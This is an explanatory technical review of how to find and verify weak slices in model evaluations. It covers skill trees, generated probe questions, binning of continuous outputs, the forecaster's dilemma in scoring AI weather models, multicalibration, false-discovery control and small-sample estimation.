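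Gupta and colleagues argue that no single level of the tree suits every model, because a strong model may fail only at narrow skills while a weak one struggles with broad ones. They compared CRAFT's search with always choosing skills from the finest level and always choosing from the level above it, then trained models on data generated for the chosen skills. CRAFT's search did best in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.7 points, and the better of the two fixed levels varied. These results only modestly support a flexible level of detail, because they also depend on how well the generated data teaches each skill.

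EvalTree and CRAFT both allow the level to vary but require slices that don't overlap. Moayeri and colleagues let a question count towards both broad and narrow skills, and towards every skill in its solution. This suits a developer who wants to look up a particular skill, but someone who wants a short list of things to fix gets many slices that contain the same failures.

### Writing new questions

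All these methods re-sort existing questions, so they can't find a weakness that those questions don't test. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions to find where a model fails.

ProbeLLM starts from benchmark questions that the model being tested got wrong. At each step, a language model either writes a question on a topic unlike those already tried (a broad move) or changes details of an earlier question, such as a name (a local move). It can run Python code and search the web to work out the correct answer.

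To decide which earlier question to build on, ProbeLLM gives each one a score:

score = f + β × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of new questions already built on it, f is the share of those that the model failed, and N is the number of attempts so far in that branch of the search. The constant β sets how strongly ProbeLLM favours questions it has rarely used. Suppose N is 12 and β is 1. A question with six failures in ten attempts scores 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10, and one with a single failure in two attempts scores 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61. ProbeLLM builds on the second, because two attempts give little evidence of how often it leads to failures.

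After the search, GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each failure. ProbeLLM clusters the failures by both the question and this description, so its slices depend partly on the tested model's output. Huang and colleagues include the description because clusters based on the question alone tend to follow the subject matter. A language model then summarises each cluster using typical failures, failures at the edge of the cluster and similar questions that the tested model got right, which helps it avoid describing the weakness too broadly.

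Huang and colleagues compared these clusters with clusters of failures from existing benchmarks:

| Model tested | Benchmarks: clusters | Benchmarks: average size | ProbeLLM: clusters | ProbeLLM: average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

For the first three models, ProbeLLM's clusters contain no more failures in total than the benchmarks' clusters, so having more failures doesn't explain why it has more clusters. But many of the failures ProbeLLM found didn't fit into any cluster, including 37% of those for Llama and about half for Claude.

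The search cost less than $0.10 per question on average. Its error rates don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because ProbeLLM looks for failures. They are more useful for comparing models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, failed 75% of the questions and had 16 clusters of failures, while GPT-5.2, from December 2025, failed 29% and had five. One of those five was about a specialised topic in spectroscopy, which few benchmarks are likely to cover in any depth.

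ProbeLLM works only with questions that have a definite answer. This excludes much of what people use chatbots for, such as advice and writing. CRAFT can handle open-ended answers, but only if someone has written criteria for them.

### Labels and grades from other models

One objection to all these methods is that they use language models to identify the skills each problem needs, and often to grade the answers too. If GPT-4o can't solve a problem, it may not correctly identify the skills needed to solve it.

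Moayeri and colleagues had three other models check GPT-4o's labels of the skills each problem requires. They mixed in unrelated skills to catch any checker that approved everything. The checkers judged 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels relevant, and people who checked a smaller sample approved 95.7%. The labels were about equally good whether or not GPT-4o had solved the problem. In one example, it misread the notes in a piece of music but still correctly listed the skills needed to read them. These results are good evidence that the labelled skills are relevant, but weaker evidence that the list is complete or that a particular skill caused a failure.

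EvalTree avoids part of the problem by giving GPT-4o mini the correct solution along with the question. But some benchmarks supply only a final answer, so GPT-4o mini had to write those solutions itself, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge may introduce errors.

Grades are harder to trust when answers are open-ended. Gupta and colleagues accept that every score in their tree depends on the model that grades the criteria, and say CRAFT needs a grader that applies them consistently. This should be easier with specific criteria than with one overall grade. For chat requests, Zeng and colleagues have GPT-4o mini compare two models' answers twice, swapping their order the second time, because model graders can favour an answer for its position. They also examined votes on Chatbot Arena and found that human grades can mislead too.

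ProbeLLM's questions with definite answers are easier to grade. Five annotators checked a sample and agreed with the grading model every time. They judged the reference answer correct for 93.6% of the questions. If the reference answers to the other 6.4% are wrong, a model's correct answers could be marked as failures. This matters little for a model that fails 75% of the questions, but it could account for about a fifth of the failures of a model that fails 29%.

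### Testing many nodes

A second objection is that EvalTree, like AutoSlicer, doesn't correct for the number of tests it runs. EvalTree applies a binomial test to the nodes of its tree, and a tree built from thousands of questions can have hundreds of nodes.

Zeng and colleagues reply that users can allow for this by choosing a lower threshold. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% on each of 1,000 skills, and each skill is tested with 20 questions. With a threshold of 50%, a skill counts as weak if the model gets five or fewer right, and about 21 skills will do so by chance. With a threshold of 40%, the limit is three, and only about one skill will count as weak by chance. But the lower threshold makes it harder to detect a skill on which the model's true accuracy is 45%, and it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false alarms.

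For four benchmarks, they also tested the reported weaknesses on questions they had kept out of the tree. They labelled the skill each question needed and placed the question under the closest matching nodes. Accuracy on questions placed under weak nodes was generally below the threshold, as expected if the weaknesses are real. Because this result pools the questions from all the weak nodes, some individual nodes could still be false alarms.

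## Where to cut a continuous output into task bins

CRAFT's graders only mark whether an answer meets a criterion, but many models produce a number, such as a house price, a drug dose or tomorrow's wind speed. When the correct output is yes or no, it already divides the cases into output slices, such as loan applicants who repaid and those who didn't. But almost every house sells for a different amount, so a slice for each correct price would hold about one case. Engineers who want output slices therefore have to cut the range into task bins.

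A badly placed bin edge can hide a weak spot, just as it can when a search divides an input such as age into ranges. Outputs also require a choice between binning by the correct value and binning by the model's prediction, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Ten customers and three sets of bins

Hernández-Orallo, Ferri and colleagues (2015), in *Binarised Regression Tasks*, describe an estate agent who predicts the largest mortgage that each customer could get. Here are ten invented customers, with amounts in thousands of dollars:

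| Customer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can borrow | 110 | 125 | 140 | 165 | 180 | 205 | 230 | 290 | 420 | 680 |
| Prediction | 120 | 115 | 120 | 145 | 240 | 145 | 250 | 300 | 370 | 640 |
| Size of error | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

The average error is 30. The agent could look for the model's weak spot with bins of equal width, with bins that hold about equal numbers of customers, or with cuts at the prices that matter to the business. Suppose that the agent sells flats for 190 and houses for 350. These are the average errors, with the number of customers in brackets:

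| Kind of bin | Edges | Bottom bin | Middle bin | Top bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 300 and 500 | 26 (8) | 50 (1) | 40 (1) |
| Equal count | 150 and 250 | 13 (3) | 40 (4) | 33 (3) |
| Decision thresholds | 190 and 350 | 24 (5) | 30 (3) | 45 (2) |

The group for which the model looks worst depends on the binning method. With equal widths, it is the one customer who can borrow between 300 and 500. With equal counts, it is the group between 150 and 250, and with the agent's own thresholds, it is the group above 350.

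Equal-width bins are easy to read, but prices, doses and wind speeds tend to have many low values and a few very high ones, which leaves the upper bins nearly empty. Equal-count bins avoid that by making the top bin very wide. Here the top bin groups someone who can borrow 290 with someone who can borrow 680.

Moving a single edge can also change which bin is worst. If houses cost 280 instead of 350, customer H moves from the middle bin to the top one. The middle bin's average error rises from 30 to 40, the top bin's falls from 45 to 33, and the middle bin becomes the worst. An engineer who chooses the edges after seeing the errors can make almost any part of the range look weak, so it is better to choose them beforehand.

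### When a cutoff drives the decision

The agent mainly cares whether the customer can afford the property, not how far off the prediction is. At a price of 190, the model is wrong about E, who can't afford the flat, and about F, who can. At 350, it is right about everyone, even though the bin above 350 has the largest average error. The model correctly predicts that I and J can afford the house.

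Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use the term *binarised regression* for this kind of problem, where the model predicts a number but the decision depends only on which side of a cutoff the number falls. They plot the share of wrong decisions against the cutoff. A prediction leads to a wrong decision at every cutoff between it and the true value, so an error of 60 produces wrong decisions across a range of cutoffs 60 wide. The area under the curve is therefore the average size of the error, which is 30 here. If property prices were spread evenly from 100 to 700, the agent would be wrong 30/600 = 5% of the time.

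Real prices bunch together. If the agent had ten properties that cost exactly what the ten customers can borrow, 11 of the 100 pairings of customer and property would come out wrong. Customers and properties both crowd into the lower part of the range, where an error of 60 can span several prices. Choosing between evenly spread and bunched cutoffs is like choosing between equal-width and equal-count bins. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues collected 20 real datasets for such problems, and an even spread of cutoffs over the whole range didn't make sense for any of them. Yet the average error, probably the most familiar score for a model that predicts numbers, treats all cutoffs as equally likely.

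The agent can also put the cutoffs into bins. To score the model on properties between 150 and 250, the agent replaces every value below 150 with 150 and every value above 250 with 250, in both the true values and the predictions. The average error is then 15, which divided by the width of the range gives 15% wrong decisions. The same calculation gives 10% for properties between 100 and 150 and 2% for those above 250. The expensive end, which looked worst under two of the edge choices above, hardly matters to the agent unless many of the properties cost close to what I or J can borrow.

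An agent who knows the cutoff in advance could instead convert the amounts in the training data into yes-or-no labels and train a classifier for that cutoff alone. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared this with training one model to predict the amount and applying the cutoff afterwards. Neither method was clearly better, except when there was little training data.

### By the true value or by the prediction

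Customer F can borrow 205, but the model predicts 145. With a bin edge at 190, F falls in the middle bin by true value but in the bottom bin by prediction. People who use forecasts tend to prefer binning by true value because, after a storm, they want to know how well the forecast did on that storm. Many statisticians object that binning by true value makes good forecasts look bad.

Suppose an outcome Y is the sum of X, which a forecaster can see, and noise, which nobody can predict. X and the noise are independent standard normals, so each averages 0 and lies between -1 and 1 about two thirds of the time. The best forecast of Y is X. In the roughly 8% of cases where Y exceeds 2, the outcomes average 2.64 and the forecasts average 1.32. The forecasts look far too low in these cases because an outcome above 2 usually needs both a high X and high noise, and the forecaster can't predict the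 noise.

A forecaster who wanted to do better on these cases could double every forecast. These are the average squared errors:

| Cases | Forecast X | Forecast 2X |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| outcome above 2 | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| X above 1, so that 2X is above 2 | 1.00 | 3.53 |

The doubled forecast has twice the error overall, yet it wins on the high outcomes.

If people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem. In one of its simulations, a deliberately bad forecast always added 2.5 to the best one. The bad forecast's squared error was 6.96 overall, against 0.67 for the best forecast, but on the highest 5% of outcomes its error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop where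 strawberries sell out by midday. If the manager checks the sales forecast only on such days, it will seem to have been too low even if it was as good as it could be.

The problem is worse when the outcome is harder to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcome more predictable, the best forecast also scored best on extreme outcomes. The problem should therefore matter more for forecasts of wind ten days ahead than for forecasts of tomorrow's wind.

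Binning by the prediction avoids this problem. When X forecasts more than 2, the forecasts and the outcomes both average 2.37. When the doubled forecast exceeds 2, the forecasts average 3.05 but the outcomes average only 1.53, so the exaggeration is visible. A forecast is *calibrated* if the average outcome matches the average prediction in every such bin.

Calibration isn't enough, though. In this example, a forecaster who always predicts 0 is perfectly calibrated, because all the predictions fall in one bin and the outcomes there average 0. But this forecaster never warns anyone. Binning by true value shows that the forecast misses every extreme.

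Prediction bins are also awkward for comparing two systems, since the two systems' predictions select different cases. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing two rainfall forecasting systems, A and B, on heavy rain. If the agency counts only the hours when A forecasts at least 20 mm, A's developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. If it counts the hours when either system forecasts at least 20 mm, B's developers can forecast exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A. Also counting the hours when at least 20 mm fell doesn't remove the incentive.

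### Splitting the error instead of the cases

Taggart's solution is to keep every case and divide its squared error into a part that belongs below a threshold t and a part that belongs above it. For a forecast x and an outcome y, the part above is

(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊

where z₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the forecast and the outcome are both below t, this comes to 0. If both are above t, it is the whole squared error. If they fall on opposite sides, it is a share of the squared error, and the rest goes to the part below. The parts always add up to the ordinary squared error, much as the estate agent's errors for different ranges of property prices add up to the average error.

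With a threshold of 2, the part above it averages 0.05 for X and 0.39 for 2X. The best forecast now scores best at the high end as well as overall, because false alarms count. Taggart proves that no forecaster can expect a better score by reporting anything other than an honest average.

### Crossing groups with prediction bins

A forecast can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for particular groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, address this by combining input slices with prediction bins. They also explain why they don't sort cases by outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are calibrated in both cities. The first city's mayor complains that the forecaster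 predicted a much higher chance of rain for its sunny days than for the other city's. That is true, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

Their standard, *multicalibration*, requires predictions to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list. The groups can overlap, and there can be a great many of them. The method for a model that predicts probabilities goes like this:

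1. Start by predicting 50% for everyone, and divide the range from 0% to 100% into bins.
2. Cross every group with every bin. Each combination is a cell, such as "coastal towns with a forecast of 70% to 80%". Ignore very small cells.
3. Find a cell where the average prediction differs from the average outcome by more than a chosen tolerance.
4. Shift all the predictions in that cell by the difference.
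5. Repeat until no cell is off by more than the tolerance.

Suppose a model gives a 75% chance of strong wind on 1,000 occasions, half of them on the coast and half inland. Strong wind follows 85% of the time on the coast and 65% inland. The model is right on average, but both cells are off by ten points, so the method raises the coastal predictions to 85% and lowers the inland ones to 65%. The method has to keep checking after these corrections, because the coastal cases now join any others that already had a forecast of about 85%, and the combined cell may be off. Correcting the coast also changes the predictions for overlapping groups, such as mountain towns.

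The shifting can't go on forever, because every shift brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. If a cell's average is off by d, shifting the cell by d lowers the average squared distance inside it by exactly d². If every cell contains at least a share β of all cases and the tolerance is α, each shift therefore lowers the average over all cases by at least α²β. If every prediction starts at 50%, that average starts at no more than ¼ and can't go below zero, so there can be at most 1/(4α²β) shifts. For a tolerance of ten percentage points and cells with at least 1% of the cases, the limit is 2,500 shifts. Estimating the averages from a sample loosens the limit but doesn't remove it. The same argument works for outputs that aren't probabilities, such as prices or doses within a known range.

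Because the cells change with the predictions, checking them repeatedly on the same data could lead to overfitting. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with techniques from research on data privacy. They also show that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. The main drawback is computing time, which grows with the number of groups, and they prove that no general shortcut exists unless some widely trusted cryptography is insecure.

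### Scoring the sparse parts of the range

Researchers in *imbalanced regression* do use bins by true value, because they want to measure how well a model performs where training examples are scarce. *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2021) introduces benchmarks for this, built from image, text and healthcare data. It separately scores the parts of the range with many, a moderate number and few training examples, so that good results on common values can't hide bad ones on rare values.

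Yang and colleagues avoid hard boundaries during training. A model that estimates ages from photographs may have few training photographs of people aged 83, but those of people aged 82 and 84 help too. So they smooth the counts of training examples across neighbouring values, and do something similar with the network's internal representations. *ConR* (Keramati, Meng and Evans, 2023) later added a training penalty that keeps the representations of rare cases from merging with those of common ones. This improved the leading methods on four benchmarks of this kind.

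These scores are hard to interpret because rare values are often extreme. The best forecast in the example has a squared error of 2.32 on outcomes above 2, more than twice its overall error, although it has no weakness that more data could fix. A training method can also improve its score on rare values by pushing all its predictions outwards, as 2X does. Measures that give rare values extra weight, such as those in *Model Optimization in Imbalanced Regression* (2022), create the same incentive. Before crediting a method with better results on rare values, it helps to check that its high predictions are still right on average. This is less of a concern for a task like estimating age from a photograph, if the photograph largely determines the answer.

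### AI weather models and record-breaking weather

Weather researchers disagreed over this question in 2026. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with HRES, a leading European model that calculates the weather from physical equations. They selected the places and times in 2020 at which the weather broke the local record for that month, including 162,751 heat records. Most of the AI models forecast temperature better overall, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at nearly every forecast range. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Press Release 040/2026* (2026) quoted one of the researchers as saying that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

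The main comparison uses a bin by true value, so it favours models that forecast extremes often. The AI models learned by minimising squared error or something similar, which leads them to predict an average of the possible outcomes, like X. HRES produces one possible course of the weather and strays further from the average. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted the misses and false alarms for heat records in 2022. Here they are next to the same figures for the example, where an extreme is a value above 2:

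| Forecast | Extremes it missed | Its warnings that were false | Warnings per extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 36% | 0.29 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| 2X | 34% | 67% | 2.02 |

Like the AI models, the best possible forecast in the example misses most extremes and gives far too few warnings. HRES looks more like the doubled forecast, at least for heat. For cold and wind, HRES forecast about as many records as occurred.

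Biegert and colleagues then scored the same forecasts in several ways. On observed records alone, HRES generally came first. On Taggart's score, it did much worse than all the AI models at longer ranges, and false alarms made up 86% of its total penalty for heat. That score isn't neutral either, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides. When they measured informativeness separately from calibration, the four models were about equally informative, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind.

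Likewise, the two forecasts in the example contain the same information, because anyone can halve 2X to get X. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, by Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), applies this idea by recalibrating every model before scoring it. GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. But the recalibration uses the same data as the scoring, so the scores measure what users could get from a corrected forecast, which may be more than they get in practice.

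Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran further checks. In one, they kept only the cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES was still more accurate. But this check leaves out every false alarm that HRES raised and GraphCast didn't. They got better evidence by varying how readily each model forecasts a record. When the models caught the same share of records, HRES gave fewer false alarms than the AI models. This result doesn't fit easily with the finding that the models were about equally informative in 2022.

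Comparing probabilities avoids much of the difficulty, because both kinds of model then have the same task. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI systems with the European centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts, using temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI systems' probabilities of record heat had 21% and 24% lower error than the physics-based forecasts. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI systems.

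Even the list of records depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. One standard reconstruction of the weather in 2022 contains 795,818 record-breaking cases and another contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI systems were clearly ahead on the first, but not consistently on the second. They were ahead by 7% to 19% on readings from 5,778 weather stations.

The best evidence on record heat favours the AI systems, though it covers only one year. Cold and wind are less settled, since Wessel and colleagues didn't test them. Someone who runs a flood barrier or a heat shelter may prefer a forecast that misses fewer events, even if it raises more false alarms. They can get this by lowering the warning threshold instead of exaggerating the forecast. In the example, warning people whenever X exceeds 1 gives the same warnings as waiting for 2X to exceed 2.

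### Choosing bins for a question

| Question | What to divide into bins | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| How close was the model when the value turned out to be extreme? | true values | even the best forecast will look too cautious |
| Can someone who sees a high prediction rely on it? | predictions | a model that never predicts anything high will pass |
| Is that also true for each kind of case? | predictions, crossed with input slices | small cells |
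| How often will decisions at a given cutoff be wrong? | cutoffs | the result depends on which cutoffs people use |
| Which of two models is better at the high end? | the squared error, with all cases kept | the relative cost of misses and false alarms |

A hospital that uses a model to recommend drug doses would need to bin its cases in more than one way. Before following an unusually high recommendation, a doctor should check whether past recommendations that high were right on average, which requires binning by recommended dose. To find patients who needed a high dose but got a low recommendation, the hospital has to bin by the dose they turned out to need. In both cases, the bin edges should come from the doses at which treatment becomes ineffective or dangerous, even if that leaves some bins with few patients.

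## Whether a weak slice is real and people read it correctly

Suppose that one of the hospital's dose bins holds 30 patients, and that the model recommended a harmful dose for six of them. That is an error rate of 20%, but another 30 patients of the same kind would probably give a different figure. The typical size of such chance differences is the *standard error*. For an error rate e measured on n separate cases, it is

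√(e × (1 − e) / n)

If a slice's true error rate is 20%, the standard error of the measured rate is 7.3 percentage points with 30 cases and 1.3 points with 1,000. A measured rate usually falls within two standard errors of the true one, so the measured rate for the 30-case slice could easily be 10% or 30%.

### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Chance matters more when an engineer measures many slices and picks the worst. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of every kind of case, and the engineer measures it on 100 slices of 30 cases each. On average, the worst slice will contain about 12 errors, an error rate of 40%, which is twice the true rate. With 1,000 cases in each slice, the worst slice's error rate would be about 23%.

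This can make a useless repair look like a success. If the engineer trains the model on more data for the worst slice and then tests it on new cases from that slice, the error rate will probably fall from 40% to about 20% even if the training did nothing.

Significance tests alone don't establish that a weak slice is real when many slices are tested. If 100 slices have no real weakness and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Slice Finder's alpha-investing allows for this, but EvalTree's tests don't.

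### Decoys and a holdout set

Repantis and colleagues built a procedure called JANUS for deciding which error patterns to report. It doesn't search for slices itself. It takes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", and checks whether each one goes with a higher or lower error rate:

1. The auditor defines every property before looking at the errors. If some errors suggested a property, they must come from cases outside the audit.
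2. JANUS divides the cases into a discovery set and a holdout set of about the same size.
3. It makes *decoys* by taking a property and shuffling its yes and no labels at random across the discovery cases. A decoy has as many yeses as the original but no longer means anything, so any lift it shows is due to chance.
4. It compares the lifts of the real properties with those of the decoys and sets a threshold. Only properties whose lift reaches the threshold, in either direction, go on to the last step.
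5. It recalculates the lift of each remaining property on the holdout set. It reports the property if the lift has the same sign as before and is at least ten points, and if there are enough cases with and without the property.

To choose the threshold, JANUS estimates what share of the properties that pass would be false findings. If there are L properties and K decoys, and R properties and D decoys pass, then

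estimated share of false findings = (L × D/K) / R

Suppose there are 10 properties and 200 decoys, and that seven properties and 20 decoys have a lift of at least 20 points. One decoy in ten passes, so about one of the ten properties would pass by chance. The estimated share of passing properties that passed by chance is therefore 1/7, or 14%. If six properties and eight decoys pass at 25 points, the share is 0.4/6, or 7%. JANUS takes the lowest threshold that keeps this share at or below 10%, so of these two it would choose 25 points.

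Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on the 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to look up codes in linked tables. They had deliberately made some questions harder, so they knew of one real pattern. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties:

| Property of the question | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Lift, discovery set | Lift, holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long chain of lookups | 65% | 7.5% | 67 | 48 |
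| long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | 55 | 42 |
| long chain, indirect question, distracting rows | 70% | 31.4% | 44 | 34 |
| long chain, distracting rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | 27 | 42 |
| long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | 27 | 30 |
| needed rows near the end of their tables | 22.5% | 50% | −25 | −30 |

The three largest lifts all shrank on the holdout set, as you would expect if luck had helped to make them the largest.

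Five of the six findings are the same finding about long chains. The figures imply that the model was wrong on 67.5% of the long-chain questions without distracting rows, which is slightly worse than with them, yet someone reading the fourth row could easily blame the distracting rows. A slice can pass every statistical check and still have a name that suggests the wrong cause.

The next tests used samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents. None of the seven properties tested on MuSiQue or the 41 on LongBench v2 passed the comparison with the decoys. SliceLine searched the same results and listed groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, where the overall rate was 44%, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, where it was 51%. JANUS didn't test these groups, which combine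 several properties, so they may be real, but the audit provides no evidence for them.

In a separate run on LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a lift of at least ten points in either direction on the discovery set, but only one of those 20 beat the decoys. Cases with many named entities, such as people and places, had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest on the discovery set, but the difference was only five points on the holdout set.

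### A standard correction does as well

Multiple tests are usually handled with p-values rather than decoys. A property's *p-value* is the probability of a lift at least as large as the one observed if the property has nothing to do with the errors. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with q/L, the second with 2q/L, and so on, where L is the number of properties and q is the false discovery rate that the auditor will accept. It selects the last property whose p-value is within its limit and all those ranked before it. With ten properties and a q of 10%, the limit is 1% for the first and 6% for the sixth.

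With q at 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six properties as JANUS in the table-lookup audit and none on the benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues then shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that no property had any real connection with them, and counted how often each method still reported something:

| Audit | Benjamini–Hochberg, before holdout check | Benjamini–Hochberg, after | JANUS, before holdout check | JANUS, after |
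|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

JANUS raised more false alarms than Benjamini–Hochberg every time. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 on LongBench v2 lowered its final false-alarm rate to 3.7%, still above Benjamini–Hochberg's. For properties fixed in advance, an auditor might as well use Benjamini–Hochberg, the standard correction, and keep the holdout check, which removed most of the false alarms from both methods.

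### Real weaknesses that a small audit misses

The *power* of an audit is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits in which one property truly raised the error rate from 40% to a higher level, and counted how often JANUS confirmed it:

| Audit size modelled on | True lift of 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Lift needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
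| Table lookups (160 cases) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| MuSiQue (150 cases) | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 (115 cases) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

An audit of this size would therefore almost always miss a ten-point weakness, which could matter a great deal in a product. Finding nothing on the two benchmarks is very weak evidence that the model has no weak slices there.

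The power is low because the sets are small. In a discovery set of 80 cases, half of them in the slice, the standard error of the lift is about 11 points, so a true lift of ten points can't be reliably distinguished from noise. The rule that the holdout lift must reach ten points lowers the power further. Even with unlimited data, JANUS would never report a true lift of eight points.

An engineer who runs a single test at the 5% level needs about 385 cases inside the slice and as many outside to detect the difference between error rates of 40% and 50% with 80% power. If the test is one of 100 and the engineer divides the 5% evenly among them, the number rises to about 915 in each group. Few rare slices have that many cases in an ordinary test set.

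### Borrowing strength from related slices

If a slice has only 30 cases, the model's results on similar slices can help to estimate its error rate. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, combine a slice's own result with a prediction based on the other slices:

estimate = w × (the slice's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the predicted rate)

w = A / (A + σ²)

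Here σ is the standard error of the slice's own rate, and A measures how far the true rates tend to lie from the predictions. The method calculates A as the average squared gap between the slices' own rates and their predicted rates, minus the part that chance would explain.

Suppose a slice has an error rate of 40% on 30 cases, the rate predicted from the other slices is 20%, and true rates typically differ from predictions by five points. Then σ² is 0.008, A is 0.0025 and w is 24%, so the estimate is 25%. With 1,000 cases, w would be 91% and the estimate 38%. In the example of 100 equally good slices, all the differences between them are due to chance, so A would be close to zero, every estimate would be close to 20%, and the slice that falsely looked weak would no longer stand out.

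Fogliato and colleagues tested this by drawing small samples from large benchmarks, where they could calculate nearly exact accuracies from the full data. On multiple-choice questions, the average squared error was about 30% lower than when they used only each slice's own result. The 95% confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, though some contained the true value only a little over 90% of the time.

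The same idea appears in *hierarchical models*, which estimate all the slices at once along with how much they vary. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a version from the UK AI Security Institute. It groups answers by question, questions by subdomain and subdomains by domain, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. The institute wants this for tests of AI agents, where one task can cost hundreds of dollars and there may be fewer than 20 results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with a *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole groups of results. The hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's.

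Regression is also useful for combinations of attributes, because groups shrink quickly as attributes are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 cases. However, the regression has to allow for combinations whose error rates differ from what the separate attributes would predict. If a model fails only on young men and older women, a regression that just adds an effect of age to an effect of sex will predict the same error rate for everyone.

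Researchers disagree about how far to trust such small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a package, evalstats, that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. Luettgau and colleagues also argue that a hierarchical model needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons. That is reasonable if the model includes every slice the engineer looked at, because it then pulls extreme results towards the rest. It can't do this if a search has already discarded the ordinary slices.

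The bigger problem is that pooling assumes a slice is probably like its neighbours, while people look for weak slices because some aren't. If the slice with 40% observed errors has a true error rate of 40%, the pooled estimate of 25% hides most of the weakness. Pooling gives better estimates on average across many slices, so it is useful for deciding which ones to test further, but a low pooled estimate is a poor reason to dismiss a small slice where mistakes would be dangerous.

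### When the same question gets different answers

A language model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces only prediction noise.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for the combined effect. With M questions and N runs of each,

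(standard error)² = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / N) / M

Suppose a slice has 20 questions, and the model has an 80% chance of getting half of them right and a 20% chance for the other half. The variance between questions is 0.09 and the variance within each question is 0.16. The standard errors are then:

| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20 questions, one run each | 11.2 points |
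| 20 questions, 20 runs each | 7.0 points |
| 20 questions, unlimited runs | 6.7 points |
| 400 questions, one run each | 2.5 points |

The second and fourth tests both produce 400 answers. An engineer who treats 20 runs of 20 questions as 400 separate cases will report a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.0. New questions, if available, are a much better use of the budget than repeated runs.

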